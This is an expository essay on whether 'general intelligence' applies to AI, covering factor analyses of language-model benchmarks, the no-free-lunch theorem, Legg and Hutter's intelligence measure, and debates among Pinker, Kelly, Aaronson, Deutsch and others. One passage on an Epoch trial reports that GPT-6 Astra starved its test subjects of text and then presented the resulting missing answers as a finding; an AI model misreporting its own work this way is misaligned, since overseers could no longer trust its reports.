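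To extract a general component, a researcher first rescales every test so that its scores have a variance of 1. With *p* tests, the total variance is then *p*. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. When every pair of tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the weights are all equal, and the variance of the sum works out as 1 + (p − 1)r. Dividing by the total gives the component's share:

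share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

If five tests are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance in their scores, which is what any one test would account for by itself. The share rises to 58% if the tests correlate at 0.47, a typical figure for humans, and to 84% if they correlate at 0.8. As the number of tests grows, the share falls towards the correlation between them.

These figures help in judging Pinker's 2022 remark to Aaronson that calling general intelligence one-dimensional means only that a principal component "can always be extracted" when variables correlate. This is literally true, since the calculation returns a first component for any table of numbers, even one of coin tosses. But that component is not guaranteed to be large.

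In a small sample, chance can inflate the first component's share of the variance. Krakauer (2026) measured this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks (standard AI tests). Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removed any real correlation between the benchmarks. The first component's share exceeded 41% in only one shuffle in twenty, compared with 90% in the real data.

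Some researchers instead use factor analysis, which models only the variance that tests share. If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, a single common factor accounts for a fraction *r* of the total variance, slightly less than the first principal component does. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not quite comparable.

### Factor studies of language models

Ilić and Gignac did an early study of this kind. The final version uses scores from March 2024, so its models are now several generations old. They started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. Their twelve tests covered factual knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.73.

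The individual correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.99, and subject matter did not reliably predict which tests would correlate strongly. The lowest correlation was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, perhaps because both sets were short. Questions on ethics and law correlated at 0.98 with questions on health.

Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, like those psychologists find in people. That statistical model gave impossible results, including negative variances, so they fitted another with a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in human samples. They did not want to call it general intelligence, partly because none of the tests measured spatial ability. The AI tests were also very long, which makes scores more reliable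 and raises correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the mean correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. One common factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark's loading on that factor (roughly, its correlation with it) was above 0.76. They saw this as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seemed to measure the same thing.

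Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people and gave them to ten models, using text and image versions of each. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker works out which pattern completes a three-by-three grid. In a spatial memory task, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes unnecessarily. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning.

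The models' average score across the new tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks, so even tests chosen to measure something more basic ranked the models in much the usual order. The image version of Raven's was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, which also tests abstract visual reasoning, but only six models had scores on both. With so few models, these figures are very imprecise, and the true value of the 0.09 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. If the exception is real, visual reasoning is a second dimension that the standard benchmarks mostly don't measure, and a general factor computed from those benchmarks can't be assumed to cover it.

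### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer looked at how the factor changed over time. The full table covers 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of its cells are empty. Early models never took the later benchmarks, and developers stop reporting scores on the old ones. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks:

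- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects
- GSM8K, school arithmetic in words
- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming problems
- GPQA Diamond, science questions at doctoral level

When Krakauer rescaled the first component to run from 0 to 100, Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat came last with 0 and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 58. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, two models that reason at length before answering, both scored 100.

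Krakauer's counts of benchmarks and pairs are inconsistent. A set of *p* benchmarks contains p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so the abstract's count of 28 positive correlations among eight benchmarks is correct. Elsewhere, Krakauer attributes the 28 to six benchmarks, which form only 15 pairs, and attributes 15 to five benchmarks, which form only 10. These errors don't affect the positive manifold, because every correlation is positive in each set, but how strong it appears depends on the set. The weakest correlation among the eight benchmarks is 0.42, whereas the set of six includes a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

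Part of the 90% share reflects progress over time, since newer models do better on every benchmark. Release date alone explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each one, the mean correlation was 0.71 and the first component's share was 77%, which is what the formula gives for five tests at that correlation. So models differ in general strength even after accounting for release date.

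Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, using every benchmark on the list except GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as a rise and fall, with the factor strongest while every company was enlarging the same kind of network, then weakening as they began to specialise, with models that reason at length, write code or use tools. This is plausible, but the last row is almost no evidence for it because it covers only four models. Even with seven models, shuffled scores gave a share of 64% or more about once in twenty tries, and with four models this would happen more often. A share of 64% among four models is therefore compatible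 with either no correlation or a strong one. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for a statistical test.

The fall from 92% to 80% is better evidence, although it rests on eight models in one period and seven in the next. It may also have happened because models were approaching full marks on the benchmarks. When they do, their scores bunch together and correlations tend to drop, even if no model has specialised. When Krakauer instead adds models to a single pool in order of release, the share never falls below 90%. No second component passed the shuffling test in any sample large enough to test.

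Krakauer finds further signs of specialisation after removing the general component. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks become negative, with a mean of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But most of this result follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general component, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to about zero. Five scores with a fixed total correlate at about −0.25 on average, because a higher score on one must be offset by lower scores on others. However, MATH and GPQA Diamond still have a positive correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval one of 0.53, which suggests a modest division between hard reasoning and routine execution.

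### Budgets, similar tests and overlapping skills

A general factor describes differences *between* models, so it reveals little about how any one of them works. If every language model consisted of forty unrelated modules, and richer companies built better versions of all forty, scores would rise and fall together across models. One factor would account for nearly all the variance, even though each model's intelligence had forty parts.

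Models differ enormously in the resources used to build them. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so model size left most of the variance unexplained. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Companies also differ in how much text they train on, how well they select it and what further training they do, and all of these can affect many abilities at once.

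The benchmarks contribute too. Most are written questions whose answers a program can check, so a model that follows written questions well has an advantage on all of those. Developers also know the benchmarks in advance and tune their models to do well on them. Krakauer points out that psychologists don't face this problem, because nobody designs people to pass intelligence tests.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916, in a reply to Spearman, that overlapping skills can produce a strong factor even without any of these influences. If a mind has a thousand small, independent skills of equal importance, and each test draws on 800 of them at random, any two tests will share about 640 skills and their scores will correlate at about 640/800, or 0.8. The first component of five such tests would account for 84% of the variance, although none of the thousand skills is general. Other psychologists have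 since proposed that abilities start out separate and help one another develop, as reading helps build vocabulary, which would also make them correlate.

Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would cause it. The studies of language models provide good evidence for such a regularity but don't establish a single cause, so Kelly can still hold that intelligence has many components. His further claim that "smarter" means nothing is harder to defend, at least for language models. Someone who knows that one model is far ahead of another on four of these benchmarks can predict with some confidence which will score higher on the fifth.

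### Constantin's question to Pinker

Pinker made his remark about principal components in reply to Sarah Constantin, who had written for Aaronson's blog. Constantin pointed out that Pinker himself defends *g* as a valid statistic for people. It accounts for much of the variation in their scores on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness. Through Aaronson, she asked him whether *g* might therefore measure something that still makes sense well above the highest human level yet seen, even if not to infinity.

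Pinker replied that *g* was "completely irrelevant to AI, AI scaling, and AI safety". He wrote that it measures differences among people, within the narrow human range, and probably reflects the overall fitness of their neural tissue. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car. A car with a more powerful engine may well also have better suspension and a better sound system, but that doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could use it to design a "supervehicle".

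He also argued that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ, computers had achieved it by the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, and old-fashioned programs could beat people at multiple-choice tests of vocabulary, analogies and puzzles like Raven's matrices. These abilities did not help anyone cure cancer, and he concluded that asking for GPT-3's IQ makes no sense.

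The point about digits is a strong argument against giving machines a human IQ score. Recalling digits predicts vocabulary in people because something about people links the two abilities, and a short program that recalls digits lacks that link. But AI systems could still have their own general factor, and the later studies found one among language models that is stronger than the one in humans. It therefore makes sense to rank GPT-3 against other language models, even if a human IQ score for it is meaningless.

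Pinker's comparison with cars has held up better. Expensive cars tend to have both good engines and good sound systems, and expensive language models tend to be good at both law and mathematics. An overall rating doesn't explain how a car or a model works, but a buyer who doesn't understand engines can still use ratings to learn that one car is better than another in most respects.

Aaronson answered that by superintelligence he meant something that would exceed the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person, rather than something with more memory or faster calculation. He saw no reason to think that human brains were near the physical limit, since the width of the birth canal and a shortage of energy had restricted their size. This is a reason, independent of *g*, to expect that minds beyond the human range are possible.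 But it leaves Constantin's question open, because no sample of people can show whether abilities would still go together in such a mind.

### Ties at the top

A general factor looks strongest in a sample that ranges from very weak to very strong models. But people choosing a model usually compare a few near the top, where models differ little in overall strength and a single score is least informative.

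Even in a wide sample, a high correlation leaves room for many reversals. If scores follow the bell curve and two tests correlate at *r*, the chance that both tests put two randomly chosen models in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If scores are normally distributed and uncorrelated across models, two tests will rank a random pair of models in the same order 50% of the time. At a correlation of 0.8, this rises to about 80%, so about one pair in five would change places between the tests. Reversals are more common among models of similar overall strength.

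The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch also calculates the index for separate fields, and the models' order depends on the field. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The scores are also imprecise. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166, two points above Lee's figure and as large a difference as the gap Lee reports between the two models.

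Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. In an October 2026 trial, its researchers gave six models eleven tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected their work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

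The average probably understates what the models can do at Epoch. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch has now partly automated that work. If researchers remove each task a model masters, the score covers only the work that still needs people.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both models, along with four other models, on real Epoch tasks. The successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places on Epoch's index. Like their predecessors, however, they fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its staff, as did the other four models.

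One employer's tasks are a narrow basis for judging a model. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used a broader test of professional work, with 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect advanced AI to matter most, and left out others such as government and real estate. A test that gave more weight to software engineering could have ranked a different model first.

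### Dogs, deer and Kelly's eight animals

Kelly conceded that the eight animals in his challenge might share some general intelligence, but said that no one could measure it. Researchers have had some success measuring it within a single species. Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer, and Krakauer cites one on mice. A dog that does well on one test tends to do well on others, and the same is true of people.

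But this kind of factor compares dogs only with other dogs. To rank a dog above or below a parrot, a researcher would need tests that are fair to both, and most tests favour some kind of body. A puzzle that requires a paw or a beak is useless for testing a whale. Even with fair tests, differences between species might not follow the same pattern as differences within a species. *The Evolution of General Intelligence*, a 2017 article by Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik that Krakauer cites, examines general intelligence across many species. According to Krakauer, the dispute over whether a general factor is a cause or only a correlation now extends to animals.

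In this respect, language models are more like members of one species than like Kelly's eight species. They have similar designs, learn from overlapping collections of text and take tests written for language models. Adding Pinker's digit-recalling program to the sample would weaken the correlations, because it would excel at one task and fail the others. MMLU would not measure a squirrel's ability to find thousands of buried acorns. The evidence for a single scale comes from comparing language models with one another, so it cannot be used to rank an octopus against a parrot, or either against GPT-6.2 Astra.

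## Is a universal learner impossible?

Neither Pinker nor Kelly proves that a universal learner is impossible, but computer scientists had already proved versions of that claim in the 1990s. The best known is the no-free-lunch theorem, which people often cite as a reason to doubt that AI can be general. The theorem is correct, but it covers all possible problems, nearly all of which nobody will ever have.

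### Three inputs and eight rules

A learner here is any procedure that uses labelled examples to guess the labels of others. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen examples when all possible problems are weighted equally, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. For yes/no labels, that average is 50%. A related theorem, which does not involve averaging, states that for every learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly.

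A case with three inputs is small enough to check by hand. A rule labels each input yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. The learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. The table compares a learner that continues the pattern, whether the labels repeat or alternate, with a contrarian that always guesses the opposite.

| Labels seen | True third label | Pattern-follower | Contrarian |
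|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes, yes | no | wrong | right |
| no, no | no | right | wrong |
| no, no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes, no | yes | right | wrong |
| yes, no | no | wrong | right |
| no, yes | no | right | wrong |
| no, yes | yes | wrong | right |

Both learners are right under four of the eight rules. So is any other learner, because exactly two rules fit any two labels it is given, and they differ on the third label, so any guess is right under only one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help, because a learner that guesses yes with probability *q* is right with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is 1/2. The proof for larger problems is the same, since half of the rules that fit the examples assign yes to any given new input.

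This result depends entirely on the equal weights. If all eight rules are equally likely, the labels are like three tosses of a fair coin, and the first two contain no information about the third. The theorem also applies equally to specialised systems. A program that had learned to read X-rays from a million examples would, on this average, be right about the next X-ray half the time. If the theorem showed that general systems cannot work, it would show the same of specialised ones.

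### Simple rules and inductive bias

Suppose instead that simple rules are more common. Let the two constant rules, all yes and all no, have a probability of 1/4 each, and let the other six have 1/12 each. After two yeses, the probability of a third is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

The first two labels now agree two-thirds of the time. The pattern-follower is right three-quarters of the time when they agree and half the time when they differ, so its overall accuracy is 2/3, while the contrarian's is 1/3. If constant rules were rarer than the others, the contrarian would be more accurate.

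A learner's *inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that make it prefer some explanations of its data to others. Without one, it could not guess beyond its examples, because many rules always fit them. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for *k* = 5. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, and intelligence tests mark that answer correct.

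To apply this preference to any kind of data, researchers need a general definition of simplicity. The usual one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. Of all strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) have programs at least *k* bits shorter than the string. For a saving of 20 bits, that is fewer than one string in 500,000. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no pattern to find.

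Goldblum and colleagues show that real data are very different. In one experiment they converted each row of tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks into a small image with one pixel per column. They then trained a network designed for photographs to predict labels from these images. The images had none of the spatial structure that such networks rely on, but the network still predicted the labels well, and its bias toward simple solutions accounted for almost all of this success.

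They found the same preference in language models. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate, and this tendency was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters favoured repetitive strings of zeros and ones over irregular ones.

Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could choose the right method for each problem, a job that a defender of specialised learners might say still requires a human expert. The program could try 100 million methods and keep the one that did best on 20,000 examples set aside for the purpose. With 99% probability, the winner's error rate on new data of the same kind would be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on those examples. Trying so many methods would be impractical, but the calculation shows that choosing a method is itself a learning problem, and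 one that doesn't need an especially large amount of data. Their experiments, which used modest datasets and models that are now old, are good evidence that a single bias can suit very different kinds of data, but they don't show how far this extends.

### A score over all computable environments

Kelly wrote in 2017 that nobody had a metric for intelligence. Legg and Hutter had proposed one ten years earlier, and it covers infinitely many problems without giving them equal weight. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, an agent chooses actions, and an environment responds with observations and rewards. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that a program can simulate, and the total reward in each is at most 1. The score of an agent π is

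Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure because it gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment but fails in very simple ones. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the best expected outcome. No computer can run AIXI, and no program can calculate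 Υ exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Legg and Hutter do not know how people would score, but they suggest that some learning algorithms might do as well as people, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

When a critic cited the no-free-lunch theorem against them, Legg and Hutter answered that it does not apply because they do not weight all environments equally. This is correct, but their weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity.

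A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe on one machine and another takes 6, and a different machine reverses these lengths. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, and agent B does the opposite. Counting only these two environments, A leads by 0.114 to 0.027 on the first machine and trails by the same margin on the second. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change like this, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

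Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can be arbitrarily large. They take any policy that a computer could follow and construct a machine that puts most of the weight on one environment, which gives no further reward to any agent that departs from the policy. The policy then scores almost the maximum on this machine, even if it consists of doing nothing. AIXI itself can score close to the minimum if its designers assumed the wrong machine. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they know of no accepted definition of a natural one. Choosing a machine therefore still means choosing weights, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel considered arbitrary.

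The same paper shows that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for each agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. Even a brilliant scientist doesn't dominate a program that does nothing. "Better at every possible task" is therefore a useless standard for comparing minds, and superintelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't have to meet it.

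### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the coin

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning software Keras, used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He reasoned that if no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He saw humans as specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky quotes Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to draw any useful conclusion about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

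Yudkowsky's own argument uses an eighteenth-century formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a 50% chance and moves towards whatever frequency the coin shows. It has an inductive bias, since it assumes the coin has some fixed frequency of heads. Yudkowsky says this bias does little harm even when there is nothing to learn, and a calculation supports him. Suppose a forecaster loses −log₂ p bits on each toss, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual result. Someone who always says 50% then loses exactly 1,000 bits over 1,000 tosses. Laplace's rule loses about 1,004 on average if the coin is fair, but only about 846 if the coin lands heads 73% of the time.

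Laplace's rule is more general than a rule that always predicts heads with 73% probability, because it can adapt to coins with other biases. But it cannot learn the pattern in a sequence that alternates between heads and tails, which a person soon notices. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above the person. It is an ideal method that weights every computable sequence by its simplicity and, like AIXI, cannot run on any computer. He concludes that some learners are more general than others, relative to the sequences that the real world tends to produce.

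Chollet doubted that a human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replies in the same terms that the part of the brain that controls movement might be like a rule that always gives heads a 73% probability, or like Laplace's rule after it has already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Both start at 73%. If the real frequency is 7%, the fixed rule stays at 73%, while Laplace's rule falls to about 13% after 1,000 tosses and just under 8% after 10,000. A strong initial bias therefore doesn't prevent a system from learning something quite different, as long as evidence can change the bias.

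Yudkowsky is right about the no free lunch theorem. Chollet's use of it assumes that all possible problems count equally, and in a world like that nothing could learn even a specialised task, such as living as an octopus. Chollet also argues that all known intelligent systems are specialised, which doesn't depend on the theorem and is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky replies that people have walked on the Moon, which their ancestors never had to do, because the Moon is enough like the Earth for learning from experience to work there. This shows that human learning extends well beyond the conditions in which it evolved, but not how many other kinds of task one learner can master.

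### Are humans general?

The dispute resumed in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which people play worse than computers because they cannot hold enough positions in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

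Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns. He argued that brains are still extremely general, and that it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, as well as science and the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is a good reply to LeCun's example of people losing to chess programs, because someone can be competent at a wide range of tasks without being the best at any of them.

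Hassabis then said that in theory a general system can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and AI models are approximately such systems. This is close to claiming universality, which he had earlier distinguished from general intelligence. Taken literally, the claim is false of every computer program. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The second program's output is a computable sequence, and the first program gets every bit of it wrong, however much time, memory and data it has.

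Solomonoff induction avoids this problem, and makes only a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, but only because no computer could run it. The argument from opposite predictions shows that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. It is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem in one respect, since it doesn't average over anything. But the sequence that defeats a particular learner is made by running a copy of that learner and outputting the opposite of each prediction, and subjects like organic chemistry and contract law aren't built that way.

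LeCun returned to the subject in February 2026 with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing "general" with "universal", because in their view humans are neither. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Evolution equipped humans for tasks that mattered to survival, such as walking, but not for tasks such as echolocation. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good only by comparison with other people. Even if brains are approximately universal computers, which Goldfeder and colleagues doubt, their finite memory, time and attention limit them to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

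People can learn only a minute fraction of all possible rules. A rule that assigns yes or no to every combination of 50 yes/no features covers 2^50 cases, about 1.1 quadrillion. Storing such a rule would usually take about 140 terabytes, because most of these rules have no pattern that would allow a shorter description. For the same reason, almost all the rules that people cannot learn are enormous tables of random answers, which nobody has a use for. The fraction that people can learn is therefore a poor measure of how specialised they are.

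Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem and support it with an argument about energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, they say, the energy for each task approaches zero. This would follow if every task got an equal share and the tasks had nothing in common. But a system could spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on without running out, much as Legg and Hutter assign weights to infinitely many environments. What it learned for one task could also help with others. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve performance if the tasks share an underlying structure.

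Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues treat any definition that covers only some tasks as inconsistent, and they criticise Chollet for writing in 2019 that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. But a general hospital doesn't treat every illness, and its name isn't a contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues also write that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is very close to what "general-purpose" means in the EU's AI Act.

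The goal they propose in place of AGI is also broad. A system with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They specify useful tasks to exclude an endless supply of useless ones, as Yudkowsky did when dealing with the theorem. They expect such systems to consist of specialised parts, and they argue separately that specialists outperform generalists. Neither view implies that a general-purpose system is impossible.

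### Universal computers

A universal computer can run any program, given enough memory and time. Alan Turing described the first one on paper in 1936, and every laptop is a close approximation. Universal computing is different from universal learning, because although a laptop can run every learning program ever written, each of those programs has an inductive bias and fails on some problems.

Kelly's objection to imitating human thought in silicon was that no real machine has unlimited memory or time. That is true, but a machine needs only enough of both for its tasks. How much memory and time it would take to imitate a brain in silicon is an engineering question, and a general-purpose system doesn't have to imitate a brain. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, similarly argues that they mistake constraints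 on evolved brains for constraints on intelligence in general.

In February 2023, Pinker made a bolder remark to the Harvard Gazette, in *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, that AGI is incoherent in the same way as a "general machine". This is wrong for machines that process information, because a universal computer is a general machine, and Turing defined it exactly. If Pinker meant a device that could do every physical job, from crossing the Atlantic to brain surgery, it would be a strange thing to build.

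Pinker accepts that such machines exist. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the podcaster Walker asked him to debate the point with David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing. Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible because a universal computer can perform any computation that a physical object can. A brain is a physical object, so some program must do whatever a brain does. Pinker agreed that one universal machine could in theory converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby. But he said that engineers would not achieve this by building a universal machine, and Deutsch agreed. Deutsch said that such a machine lacks knowledge, which someone or something has to create.

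This concession greatly limits what universality can prove. If a disease is curable, some program prints the instructions for curing it, but knowing that the program exists doesn't help a doctor find it. Similarly, Deutsch's argument establishes that a program for general intelligence exists, but not how long it is, how anyone could find it, or whether it would run fast enough to be useful. Pinker can accept all of Deutsch's premises and still doubt that AGI is coming, but he can no longer say that the idea makes no sense.

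Pinker and Deutsch disagreed about whether people would want a general system. Pinker saw no reason to hope that ChatGPT would eventually drive, because driving needs different knowledge and works on a different timescale. Deutsch replied that half a century ago the electronics in his washing machine could only have run a washing machine, but now it contains a universal computer, because mass-produced general chips became cheaper than custom circuits. Pinker answered that nobody should try to play video games on that chip, and Deutsch agreed that graphics and other connections with the outside world would always need special hardware. The washing machine is still a counterexample to Pinker's claim that specialisation is simply more efficient, because a manufacturer may choose a general device for a single task to save money.

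Deutsch's second argument for generality was that nobody can say in advance which knowledge a hard problem will require, so a creative system must not have a fixed limit on what it can consider. In 1900, for example, nobody trying to work out how to generate plentiful electricity would have guessed that the answer lay in the uranium atom, and a machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that such a system might need unlimited access to knowledge, and objected only that it need not be free to choose its own goals. His view of the range of knowledge a problem-solver might need was therefore closer to Deutsch's than his remark about incoherence suggests.

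### Random labels and language models

Language models have inductive biases, some from the design of the network and many more from their training text. The theorem applies to them as it does to any learner. If someone tossed a coin to assign yes or no to each of a million invented names and showed a model half of the list, the model would guess correctly for about half of the remaining names, and so would a person. Goldblum and colleagues add a limitation specific to the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer performs a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it fails at some problems whose very simple solutions require repeating a step many times. Letting the model write out its reasoning helps, but it can take only a finite amount of text into account.

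A language model that can translate Finnish, write software and prove theorems does not disprove the claim that a universal learner is impossible, because all of those tasks are full of patterns and people had written a great deal about each of them before any model was trained. Pinker was also right that possible knowledge is infinite and that no system will ever hold all of it.

None of this supports Kelly's prediction that no AI will be general-purpose. A general-purpose system has to be competent at a wide range of tasks, but it can fail to learn nearly all mathematically possible rules, as every human does. To use the impossibility of a universal learner as an argument against general-purpose AI, someone would have to show that the tasks people care about have too little in common for one learner's biases to suit them all. A theorem that treats every possible rule alike cannot show that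 about tasks such as law, chemistry and conversation.

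## Is a general model a bundle of special-purpose parts?

Pinker describes intelligence as a contraption of gadgets to argue that the tasks people care about have too little in common. If every kind of problem needs its own module, there is no general ability for engineers to build. He put this more strongly in his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, writing that if intelligence means using information to attain a goal in an environment, "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that the future of AI holds "just better and better gadgets".

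### Symons, the Swiss army knife and Minsky

The argument comes from evolutionary psychology. In 1992 the anthropologist Donald Symons wrote that there is no general problem solver because there is no general problem. An animal has to find food, choose a mate and pick a place to live, and Symons thought one mechanism could not do all of this, just as one organ could not both pump blood and digest food. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, his colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared the mind to a Swiss army knife with a blade for each task. (Kelly later used the same knife as his example of a machine that does several things passably.) Pinker brought their view to a wide audience in *How the Mind Works* (1997).

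Symons's slogan doesn't rule out a general problem solver, because one procedure can solve many specific problems. Every sum is a specific one, such as 36 + 59, but the same procedure adds any two numbers. Pinker's count of intelligences has the same weakness, since the number of different problems doesn't determine how many mechanisms are needed to solve them.

Tooby and Cosmides had better reasons for thinking that a mind needs special-purpose parts. A good meal and a good mate have little in common, so a general learner would have no single standard of success to learn from. An animal also can't learn some facts that matter to it from experience in its lifetime, such as the harm that inbreeding does to later generations. And a learner with no built-in idea of what to consider faces more possible actions than it could try.

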